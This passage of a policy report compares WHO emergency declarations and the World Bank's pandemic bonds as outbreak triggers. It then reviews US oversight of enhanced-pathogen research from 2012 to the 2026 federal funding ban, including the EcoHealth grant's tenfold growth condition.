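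In the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Congo), the committee met promptly and advised against a declaration three times, in October 2018 and in April and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had spread to Uganda. The committee's acting chair said a declaration would gain little and might do a lot of harm, because neighbouring countries could respond by closing borders. Critics replied that the definition doesn't require a declaration to be useful, so the committee was adding its own test. The Director-General declared an emergency in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

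The committee's worry was reasonable, since WHO still warns that border closures push people onto unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. But if officials hold back a warning because they expect others to overreact, people can no longer judge how bad an outbreak is by whether a warning has been issued.

The COVID-19 declaration was much faster but still controversial. The committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week before declaring an emergency. Critics, including the American government, accused him of deferring to China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, later concluded that the outbreak had probably met the definition by 22 January.

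A delay of eight days matters when an epidemic doubles every few days, but more time was lost after the declaration, because many governments did little in February. Some acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. That word had no legal meaning in the regulations, and he had declared the formal emergency six weeks earlier.

### A higher tier

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the new wording. Its main addition is a "pandemic emergency", an emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

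- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action across whole governments and societies.

Whenever the Director-General declares an emergency, he must now also decide whether it is a pandemic emergency. The definition includes "high risk", so he can act before the damage appears. Under that wording, COVID-19 would arguably have qualified in January 2020.

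If a government refuses WHO's help with a serious outbreak, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, replacing "may" in the old text. During an emergency of either tier, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, drugs and other health products. Countries promise to help, subject to their own laws and resources.

The new tier would have helped most with the confusion of March 2020. It would have done much less to prevent the delays of 2014 and 2019, which came before any declaration. Members considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, much like the intermediate level that the 2015 panel had wanted. Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments as a whole, seven of them because they first needed approval from their parliaments. A pandemic emergency would therefore have an uncertain legal status in some of the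 countries that matter most.

### Ebola in 2026

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists only eight confirmed cases in Congo, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Uganda had two confirmed cases, in travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other.

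Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many infected people had not been tested. This was a reason to act, as were the deaths of health workers and unexplained clusters of deaths across Congo's Ituri province. A formula based on confirmed deaths would have registered almost nothing that day.

Tedros told reporters on 20 May that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low worldwide.

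On 22 May, WHO recommended tracing contacts for 21 days, screening travellers as they leave the affected countries and running clinical trials, among other measures. It advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers. By then, WHO had released $3.9 million from its contingency fund.

The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic in Congo. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that in August the committee described the epidemic's growth and spread there as "of grave concern", although Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and the virus had reached Kenya and Nigeria. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to the response. Of the 720 most recent deaths, 452 happened outside treatment centres, so health workers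 were still finding many patients late or not at all. On 18 November Tedros extended the emergency.

The decision in May took very little time, but the virus had already been circulating undetected for a good while. Changing the declaration procedure would not shorten that delay before detection.

Helen Clark, who co-chairs the Independent Panel, made a broader complaint in October 2026: "Once a public health emergency is declared, it means we're already acting too late" (Cullinan, 2026). Her example was mpox, a viral disease that had caused sporadic outbreaks in Africa for over 50 years. WHO declared an emergency in 2022, after mpox spread to rich countries. Those countries got vaccines, while Congo, the centre of the disease, did not. By 2023 a new variant was spreading there, and WHO declared another emergency in August 2024.

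Part of this delay comes from the definition of an international emergency, which excludes an outbreak that kills people in one country for decades unless it endangers other countries. Clark's remedy is permanent spending on local health care and detection. Like the positive neutral buffer for banks, this protection is in place before a trigger is reached.

### How the bonds worked

The World Bank created its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility because donors had been slow to send money during the West African epidemic. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that work like insurance. Donors, chiefly Germany and Japan, subsidised the high interest paid to investors. If an outbreak met the conditions, the investors lost some or all of their money, which went to the poorest countries. The Bank called this the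 insurance window.

The conditions differed by disease. For Ebola and related viruses they were, in outline:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died, by laboratory-confirmed count.
- At least 20 of those deaths were in a second country.
- The number of cases was still growing.
- Confirmed cases made up at least a fifth of all reported cases.

The payment was $45 million at 250 deaths, $90 million at 750 and $150 million at 2,500. An outside company, AIR Worldwide, determined whether a threshold had been reached, so neither the World Bank nor the investors could dispute it. The company relied on published case reports and did not count cases or deaths itself.

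The Bank had estimated that such a facility could have released $100 million for West Africa in July 2014, some weeks before WHO's declaration and about three months before money arrived on that scale. The estimate is plausible because that epidemic was large and killed many people in three countries, but few other Ebola outbreaks had resembled it.

### Ebola in Congo pays nothing

The Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018 passed 250 deaths within months and eventually killed more than 2,200 people. Uganda caught its few imported cases quickly and had only a handful of deaths, well short of the 20 required in a second country, so the insurance window paid nothing. Without that condition, it would have paid $90 million.

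This was a clear missed alarm, because the formula did not trigger a payment even though WHO had declared an emergency and aid agencies were short of money. The formula also penalised success, since Uganda's good work at the border prevented the payment.

Congo did receive about $61 million from the facility's separate cash window, a smaller fund that the Bank and its donors could spend at their discretion.

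Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic risk at the World Bank, argued in 2019 that the bonds' design was bound to fail because they paid out only after an outbreak had grown large. A small sum in the first weeks can stop an outbreak that even a large sum often can't stop after twelve weeks. Critics also complained that donors were paying investors generous interest while responders went without funds.

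The World Bank argued in its defence that the insurance window was for rare outbreaks across several countries and the cash window was for smaller or earlier ones. In *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the Bank also stresses that the money could go straight to governments and to approved responders such as WHO and UNICEF, and that the facility only complemented the Bank's much larger lending to the poorest countries.

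This argument has some merit. Investors charge more to cover a common event than a rare one, so looser conditions would have meant higher premiums or smaller payouts. But that is a reason for the donors to have given cash directly instead. Insurance suits a loss too big for the donors to bear, and Germany and Japan could easily have afforded $90 million.

### COVID-19 pays late

COVID-19 met the conditions on 31 March 2020, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. AIR Worldwide reported this in mid-April. On 27 April the facility's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries (World Bank, *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries*, 2020). That was the most the contracts allowed for a coronavirus. Holders of the riskier bonds lost all their principal, and holders of the safer ones lost about a sixth of theirs.

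The bond money came 88 days after WHO's declaration and averaged about $3 million per country. The twelve-week wait accounts for most of the delay, but nearly four weeks of the delay came after the virus had met every condition. An automatic trigger can still lead to a slow response if someone has to confirm the reading and then decide how to divide the money.

The delay looks less serious for the recipients. When the conditions were met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), so the money may have reached many of them before their epidemics peaked. But they were testing few people, and the count probably understated how far the virus had spread.

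The payout exceeded all the public money invested in the facility, as Meenan points out in *The future of pandemic financing*, so donors did not lose out in the end. This answers the charge that the bonds only enriched investors, but it is weak evidence that the trigger was well designed, because a once-in-a-century pandemic happened to arrive in the last months of a three-year contract. If it had come a year later, investors would have kept their principal.

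The Bank dropped its plans for another round of bonds and closed the facility on 30 April 2021. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, an opinion piece in Devex, accepts much of the criticism but argues that the Bank should have repaired the facility, because the alternative is to beg for money after each outbreak has begun.

### Judgement against formula

Neither the formula nor the officials were consistently faster. In West Africa the formula would probably have triggered a few weeks before WHO declared an emergency. For COVID-19 WHO acted two months before the formula triggered, and in Congo the formula never triggered. The officials were erratic, taking from a month to nearly a year, but they declared an emergency each time.

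The difference comes largely from the evidence each could use. WHO's definition is about risk to other countries, so Tedros could act in May 2026 on a high share of positive tests and a few travellers. The bonds depended on deaths that had already happened, in both the first country and a second. Had they still existed, their twelve-week wait would have prevented any payment for that outbreak before August. Even with more than 5,000 dead in Congo, they would have paid only if 20 people had died elsewhere. A rule that requires confirmed deaths abroad takes effect only after the international spread it is meant to prevent.

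In return, the formula gave certainty about who would be paid and when. A government could not persuade AIR Worldwide to withhold a payout to protect the country's tourist trade, and donors could not hold back money because their budgets were tight. The Bank still faced pressure in 2017, when it had to write conditions that investors would accept. Aid agencies that disliked the result in 2019 could not appeal, because the contracts could not change until they expired.

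The two designs also give governments opposite incentives when reporting figures. A government that reports an outbreak to WHO risks losing trade and visitors, which is a reason to report less. Under the bonds, more confirmed deaths meant larger payouts. I know of no evidence that any government inflated its count, and the payouts were small compared with the damage an outbreak does to an economy.

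One compromise would be for the bonds to pay out automatically whenever WHO declares an emergency. This would have sent money to Congo in July 2019 and to every poor country in early 2020. But investors would find such bonds hard to price, because they would be betting on the decisions of one official, WHO's Director-General. The Director-General would also know that each declaration took money from investors and gave it to poor countries. WHO's members have already moved some way toward giving declarations automatic effects. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 and which still needs ratification, a declaration by the Director-General would create legal duties for the countries that join. Governments and companies would then have more reason to pressure the Director-General.

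## US review of enhanced pathogen research, 2011 to 2025

WHO's declarations and the pandemic bonds took effect only after people had fallen ill. Rules on laboratory research can take effect earlier, because scientists who want to make a virus more dangerous usually have to apply for funding first. Since 2012 the United States has written several such rules, each with a different test for which experiments need further review.

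Enhancing a pathogen means changing it so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or gets past existing immunity. This is a small part of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait, and most of which is harmless. Scientists enhance pathogens to learn which changes to watch for as viruses constantly mutate in nature. In *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, seven of eight experts said such experiments had advanced knowledge of pathogens. Seven of the eight also said the experiments carry risks, which include laboratory infections, theft of a modified virus and misuse of published results.

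The rules began with experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes kills people who handle infected poultry but seldom spreads between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reported that they had modified the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets' airways resemble ours, so the result suggested that H5N1 could evolve to spread between people. Two laboratories now held a virus that might start a pandemic if it escaped, and the teams were about to publish how they had made it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, first asked the journals to leave out the details, then supported publishing revised versions. Both studies appeared in 2012. No federal rule had required a review of these risks before NIH funded the work.

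### A list of agents and a list of experiments

The US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012 and a second in September 2014. The term means legitimate science whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. The first policy required federal agencies to look for such projects among those they funded, and the second required universities and other research institutions to look for them too.

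A project needed oversight if it met three conditions. It had to use one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and it had to involve one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to transmit. Reviewers also had to judge that they could reasonably anticipate serious misuse of the results. Checking the first condition was nearly automatic, while the third depended on the reviewers' opinion.

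The researcher was supposed to flag the project. A committee at the institution then assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it, which the funding agency had to approve. This response was fairly light. A plan might change the experiment's design, tighten security or include tests of whether existing drugs still worked. NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents.

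A list is easy to check, but it misses any pathogen not yet added. The 15 agents all came from a longer list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register with the government and accept inspections. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which maintains the human part of that longer list, kept the new coronavirus off it during COVID-19. Adding the virus would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample and limited much vaccine and drug work to registered laboratories with vetted staff. The law lets CDC waive these duties in an emergency, but only for 60 days.

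In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told CDC about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. That November CDC added one kind of hybrid to the register, made by inserting genetic material from the 2003 SARS virus into the COVID-19 virus. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted results from a hybrid of two strains of the COVID-19 virus, which the new entry did not cover.

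### The pause of October 2014

Two accidents in the summer of 2014 made officials more cautious. CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they mistakenly believed they had killed, and researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a government cold room. Neither involved an enhanced pathogen, but both showed that well-funded federal laboratories could lose track of dangerous material.

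On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH identified 21 such projects. The government also asked scientists with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily. Work on naturally occurring strains could continue unless the researchers had reason to expect the same effects.

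In January 2017 the White House said that a department could resume funding once it had adopted an acceptable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, did so on 19 December, ending the pause after 38 months, although scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were.

### A judgement instead of a list

The new procedure, called P3CO for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", replaced the list of agents with a description. A potential pandemic pathogen was one "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in people, and likely to be highly virulent. An enhanced one had become this dangerous because someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The rule did not cover natural strains, surveillance or vaccine development.

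An NIH institute or other HHS funding agency screened the proposals it was considering funding. If it could reasonably expect a proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it referred the proposal to a committee of officials from across the department. The committee applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

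In principle this design is better than a list because it can cover a virus nobody has seen before. But it depends on someone at the funding agency recognising the danger. The department committee could not review a proposal unless the agency referred it.

Funding agencies referred four projects, which HHS lists on its website:

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu comes to spread through the air | Approved with changes |
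| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhancement work dropped, the rest funded |
| 2024 | Undisclosed, mostly enhancement | Not funded |

According to HHS, the committee found the enhancement work in the 2019 project unacceptable as proposed, but GAO was told that the committee would have accepted it with more safeguards. In both accounts, NIH funded only a version without enhancement.

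The agencies made only four referrals in about seven years, while 200 to 300 projects a year used listed agents. Most of those projects probably didn't involve enhancement, so the comparison can't show how many the agencies should have referred, but it does show how much depended on the first check.

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others would take it to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was subjective, but NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough. The NIH institute that funds most of this research, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had written its own guidance telling staff to "err on the side of inclusion". GAO reasonably took this as a sign that the criteria were not clear.

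NIAID also had a conflict of interest, because its reviewers had already judged the science worth funding by the time it decided whether to refer a project. Internal committees made the referral decisions. GAO did not fault their independence but concluded that HHS could not be sure of seeing every relevant proposal. GAO also criticised the secrecy of the department committee, whose members HHS would not name. HHS said that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research.

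The NSABB reviewed the same policy and came to similar conclusions. According to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, the board found that NIH referred few projects and that privately funded work went largely unseen. P3CO covered only research funded by HHS, although the board had recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of the funder.

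### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold rule

One NIH grant included a numerical threshold, which the general policies lacked. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, won the grant in May 2014 to study the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. It passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose scientists built chimeras, viruses that combine parts of different coronaviruses.

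In May 2016 NIAID read EcoHealth's progress report and warned that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the chimeras were highly unlikely to be dangerous and, to keep working, proposed a trigger. If one of the chimeras grew faster than a set benchmark, EcoHealth would stop experiments with that virus, tell NIAID immediately and help decide what to do next. In July NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply and made the trigger a condition of the grant.

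A chimera crossed the threshold if it grew to more than ten times the count of its parent strain (one log). NIH officials told GAO that they chose growth because nobody had data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were. Growth was a rough proxy, since a virus can grow quickly in the laboratory without spreading well between people, and vaccine makers deliberately develop fast-growing strains.

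When P3CO replaced the pause, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided that the new policy did not apply either. NIH reasoned that these bat viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they infected people, and it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. Studies published in 2013 and 2015 had already found that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. The policy was meant for unfamiliar threats, but it left out these viruses because too little was known about them, so the growth condition became the main safeguard.

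The grant's fifth year ended in May 2019. EcoHealth's report was due by the end of that September, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. NIH concluded from the report that a chimera had grown more than tenfold better than its parent, and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. The Intercept (2023) cites a letter from NIH to Congress saying that one chimera unexpectedly made mice sicker than the natural virus did. NIH and prominent scientists say that these experiments could not have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, because the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

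EcoHealth disputed both the lateness and the result. It said that its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but that NIH's website locked them out when the grant was renewed and NIH did not answer their questions. It also said that it had described the same experiment in its fourth-year report in April 2018 and held a call with NIH that July, and that NIH raised no concern until well after ending the grant in 2020.

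EcoHealth said that the laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genome, including those from dead and incomplete virus, whereas "growth" normally refers to infectious virus. The chimeras were ahead early in the experiment, but the difference had disappeared by the end. The experiment used few mice and had not been repeated.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit of the grant, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), faults both NIH and EcoHealth. The auditors found no evidence that EcoHealth had finished uploading the report in 2019 or had told NIH about technical trouble. They agreed with NIH that a routine progress report doesn't count as immediate notice, but NIH had never explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should give notice. NIH's rules required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but it took almost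 two years.

The auditors did not judge the science, and nobody has settled whether the two reports described the same experiment. In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth passed the request to the Wuhan institute and got no reply. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had told it to stop funding the institute 18 months earlier, and that relations between the US and Chinese governments had since collapsed.

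If NIH's account is right, the grantee failed to report a reading above the threshold and the agency didn't notice the missing paperwork. If EcoHealth's account is right, NIH had the reading in 2018 and did nothing. In either case, nobody made the decision that the threshold was meant to trigger.

The condition could have prevented much of this by naming the measurement, the day of the experiment on which to take it and a deadline in hours for reporting it, and by requiring the laboratory to send its raw data to NIH during the work. As written, it relied on a laboratory in another country to take the reading and report it to the grantee, which then reported to NIH. NIH had no direct relationship with the laboratory.

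NIH's penalties came late and mostly for other reasons. In April 2020, amid suspicion that the pandemic had started at the Wuhan institute, NIH terminated the grant "for convenience". The inspector general found that this was not a valid ground and that NIH had failed to tell EcoHealth of its right to appeal. NIH reinstated the grant in July 2020 but immediately suspended it. In August 2022 it permanently ended the Wuhan part of the grant and required inspections of EcoHealth's other partners every six months. EcoHealth repaid $89,171 in disallowed costs, about 1 percent of its NIH awards. In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five years.

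### How wide to cast the net

The NSABB sent its final recommendations to the health secretary in March 2023. It called for review of changes to any pathogen, including one not yet known to threaten people, if the result could be even moderately transmissible or virulent. It also called for an end to the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Under the first recommendation, NIAID could not have excluded the EcoHealth chimeras from review merely because the parent viruses were not known to have infected people.

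Many scientists thought this went too far. Awesome Capital's *White House seeks input on tightening rules for risky pathogen research* (2023), a reposted news report, describes concern that the changes would hamper routine studies important to public health. By September 2023 the White House was asking for ideas on how to narrow them. The worry about vaccines is understandable, since making a fast-replicating strain is an ordinary step in producing one. CDC was reluctant to regulate the COVID-19 virus because of the same concern that a broad rule would slow efforts to stop a disease.

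Review can also delay a project for years. The two bird flu projects referred in 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013. The pause stopped their enhancement work in 2014, and NIAID released the money only in 2019, after the committee had found both acceptable. The researchers lost more than four years to what was, from their point of view, a false alarm.

One of GAO's eight experts made a more basic objection, that scientists can't predict the risks of these experiments and that people overstate them because they distrust scientists. But if the risks are that hard to predict, a rule that depends on what researchers anticipate will also miss dangerous projects, which is a reason to check results during the work as well as proposals before it, as the EcoHealth condition was meant to ensure.

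Some scientists, as well as campaigners, wanted tighter rules. The Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023) praised recommendations in the board's draft on behalf of some of the 31 people who had called for stronger policies the year before. IFP, a think tank, supported the recommendations and wanted a single policy for all federally funded research. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023) also welcomed the review. The argument was therefore mostly about how much research the rules should cover.

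Critics also say the research has smaller benefits than its defenders suggest. Two papers that GAO reviewed argue that enhancing bird flu and bat coronaviruses has not led directly to any vaccine or drug. GAO's experts split four to four on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines or drugs. Defenders reply that some knowledge can't be gained any other way. That knowledge may be useful now, since H5N1 has spread to American dairy cattle, and 41 people had caught it from commercial herds by December 2025. Scientists are watching the virus for mutations that would help it spread between people, and the ferret studies gave them some idea of which ones matter.

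None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that definitely came from an enhanced pathogen, although one of its experts was convinced that COVID-19 did. The lack of a confirmed outbreak is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories do the work. Because the possible harm is so large, it makes sense to refer projects readily, as long as the review is quick. The American system instead referred very few projects, and the two projects caught by the pause waited a very long time.

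### Two categories in 2024

In May 2024 the White House replaced the dual-use policies and P3CO with a single policy with two categories. Category 1 kept the earlier combination of listed agents and listed types of experiment, but made both lists much longer. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and the starting pathogen no longer had to be a known pandemic threat. The policy also defined an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with more than a trivial likelihood, even if they were far from certain.

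*NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explains the new procedure to university administrators. The researcher and a university committee classify the project at the application stage and as the work proceeds. NIH must verify the classification and approve a plan to reduce the risks before the research can go ahead. A Category 2 project also needs approval from a department committee, whose advice was not binding under P3CO. Universities report on Category 1 projects once a year and on Category 2 projects twice a year.

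Regular reports and repeated classification might have caught a case like EcoHealth's sooner. But the institution applying for the grant now made the first assessment, so NIH's check mattered even more. The policy still didn't cover privately funded research, although NIH "strongly encourages" universities to review it too.

West and Bohn expected that university committees would have to assess substantially more projects, including work with tiny amounts of toxin that had previously been exempt. NIH published its instructions on 10 January 2025, leaving universities less than four months to find all their affected projects. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it.

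## The 2026 US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, suspended federal funding for research that might make a pathogen more dangerous and required officials to write a replacement for the 2024 policy. Projects therefore stopped before anyone had written the rule that would decide whether they could continue. In June, NIH told universities how to identify what the order calls "dangerous gain-of-function research" (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

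NIH suspended 40 projects that year, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news story in the journal *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not use pathogens directly. NIH has paused several more projects since.

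The replacement took more than fourteen months. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026 and was released on 28 July. Earlier policies required extra review of risky experiments, but this one bans federal funding for the most dangerous of them and keeps review for doubtful cases.

### The seven outcomes

The trigger has two parts. First, the research must involve a biological agent and at least one of these outcomes:

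- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resist drugs or other protection, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
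- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the influenza virus of 1918

These closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 dual-use policy, but that policy's list of agents is gone. "Biological agent" now covers any microbe, toxin or infectious material, or a component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food (as mould does) or damage equipment.

The second part of the trigger, which has to exclude the mould, is that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on areas such as public health, farming, the economy or national security, which is hardly more exact than the phrase itself. Its examples are more helpful. They include a disease that spreads out of control and fills hospitals until the health system can't function properly, and the loss of trade in an important farm product.

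Suppose a researcher makes a tuberculosis strain that resists one drug, to learn how resistance arises. This experiment produces the third outcome. Whether it meets the second part depends on how easily the strain could escape, how many other drugs still work and how much damage counts as substantial. I expect most experts would clear it, but an official who worries about being blamed could reasonably decide otherwise.

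### Banned or only suspect

The policy bans funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and also meets the second part. Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of them is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may fund such research after a new review body has checked that it does not fall under the ban.

The boundary between the two groups therefore depends on probability, but the policy gives no figure for it. The policy defines "has the potential" as meaning that experts would expect the outcome with more than a trivial likelihood, much as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated". This is the minimum likelihood for review. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so an experiment with a 10 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible could fall into either group.

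Under a footnote, reviewers must also weigh a project's contribution to vaccines, drugs and other medical defences against its possible harm. Two projects with the same virus and the same risk could end up in different groups because one is more useful.

The policy treats foreign research differently. It prohibits federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by a listed institution or person in any other foreign country. The government is to publish the lists and review them every year. This is close to an automatic trigger, since anyone can check whether a laboratory is on a list. For other foreign research, the funding agency must judge whether local oversight meets American standards. The lists would have been a much simpler barrier to the Wuhan grant than the tenfold growth condition, but they also stop harmless work in the same places.

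### One proposal, step by step

A virologist at an American university might want to know which mutations would let a bird flu virus infect pigs. Changing a virus's range of hosts is one of the seven outcomes.

Before applying for a grant, the researcher must decide whether the project meets either definition and declare her conclusion in writing. If she thinks it might, she works with her university's institutional review entity on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The entity is a panel of at least five people with relevant expertise and no stake in the project. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

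The funding agency then does its own check for risks that she and the university may have missed. If it is considering funding the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must show how she will change the experiment, for example by using a weakened strain, so that it doesn't become dangerous gain-of-function research.

The agency sends all this to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". Agencies can ask for a 30-day review if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency makes the funding decision, and the policy doesn't state whether the agency can overrule a negative recommendation.

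A ninety-day review would be far quicker than the earlier system, but whether the panel can meet that limit depends on the number of cases. NIH used to support 200 to 300 projects a year with listed agents. If the panel received that many cases, it would have to finish four to six reviews a week. Many of those projects would never need review, but the new definition covers far more agents, and other departments will send cases too.

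If the virologist gets her grant, the university panel checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the research may have become dangerous gain-of-function work, for example because the virus has begun to spread through the air between her pigs, she has to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

The 24-hour reporting limit is clearer than the immediate notice that NIH required of EcoHealth, but the new duty has no numerical threshold like EcoHealth's tenfold one. Virologists must judge for themselves whether a result is dangerous enough to report. The review body, which will write its own procedures, could still require each risk plan to name a measurement and the value at which work stops.

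### False declarations

The system starts with researchers reporting the indicator themselves, so it depends heavily on the penalties for getting it wrong. A researcher or university can lose current federal funding for a violation and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the university's.

Grant agreements must state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from anyone who obtains federal money by deception, but only if the false statement was material to payment. The new clause makes materiality easier to prove.

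The penalties also apply to a researcher who fails to "recognize and report" an unexpected danger, so an honest mistake may be punishable. A researcher who wrongly declares a project safe could lose five years of funding, whereas declaring a harmless project potentially dangerous brings extra paperwork and perhaps a 90-day wait. Sensible researchers will therefore flag any project they have doubts about, or choose another subject.

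This reverses the incentive under P3CO, under which funding agencies referred very few projects. The risk now is over-reporting. If the panel receives too many trivial cases, it will take longer to review every case and may read the serious ones less carefully.

The panel may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative declarations each year to catch projects that nobody flags. The policy sets no minimum audit rate and no budget for audits. If the panel audited 25 percent, a researcher who filed four false declarations would have a 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 percent chance of at least one audit; if it audited 2 percent, the chance would be about 8 percent. NIH alone funds thousands of new projects a year, so I expect the actual audit rate to be much closer to 2 percent than to 25.

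It is also unclear what an audit would involve. The surprise re-checks in Gujarat covered a similar share of readings, but the re-checkers measured the pollution again. An auditor who only rereads a proposal could spot a danger visible from the start, but not a virus that changed unexpectedly in the laboratory.

### Computers and private money

The ban doesn't cover purely computational research unless a listed foreign entity is involved. A scientist can use a federal grant to design a new pathogen on a computer, with or without an AI model. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the pathogen in a laboratory.

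Drawing the line there is reasonable because a design can't infect anyone, many designs won't work, and the same methods help to develop vaccines. But the policy counts the spread of dangerous information among the harms that laboratory research can cause, and a working design is also dangerous information. Once a scientist publishes one, someone without federal funding could try to build it.

The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor biology and AI, including computational research. The policy gives this group no deadline, no indicator to watch and no power to act on what it finds. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that a month earlier Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others had asked lawmakers to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would add a check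 between design and laboratory work, regardless of who funded the research.

Privately funded research is the other large gap. A company that takes no federal funding has no duties under the policy. The policy only "strongly" encourages it to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of getting federal funding later. A university that takes federal funding must assess all its life sciences research, including privately funded projects. It must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones to its main federal funder once a year, but it doesn't have to stop them.

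The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would need further legislation, and an interagency group is to look into rules for private work. Until then, the ban may move some experiments to private laboratories, where the government would know less about them. The policy also places no requirements on journals, though it suggests editors might review such papers more strictly.

### One text, two readings

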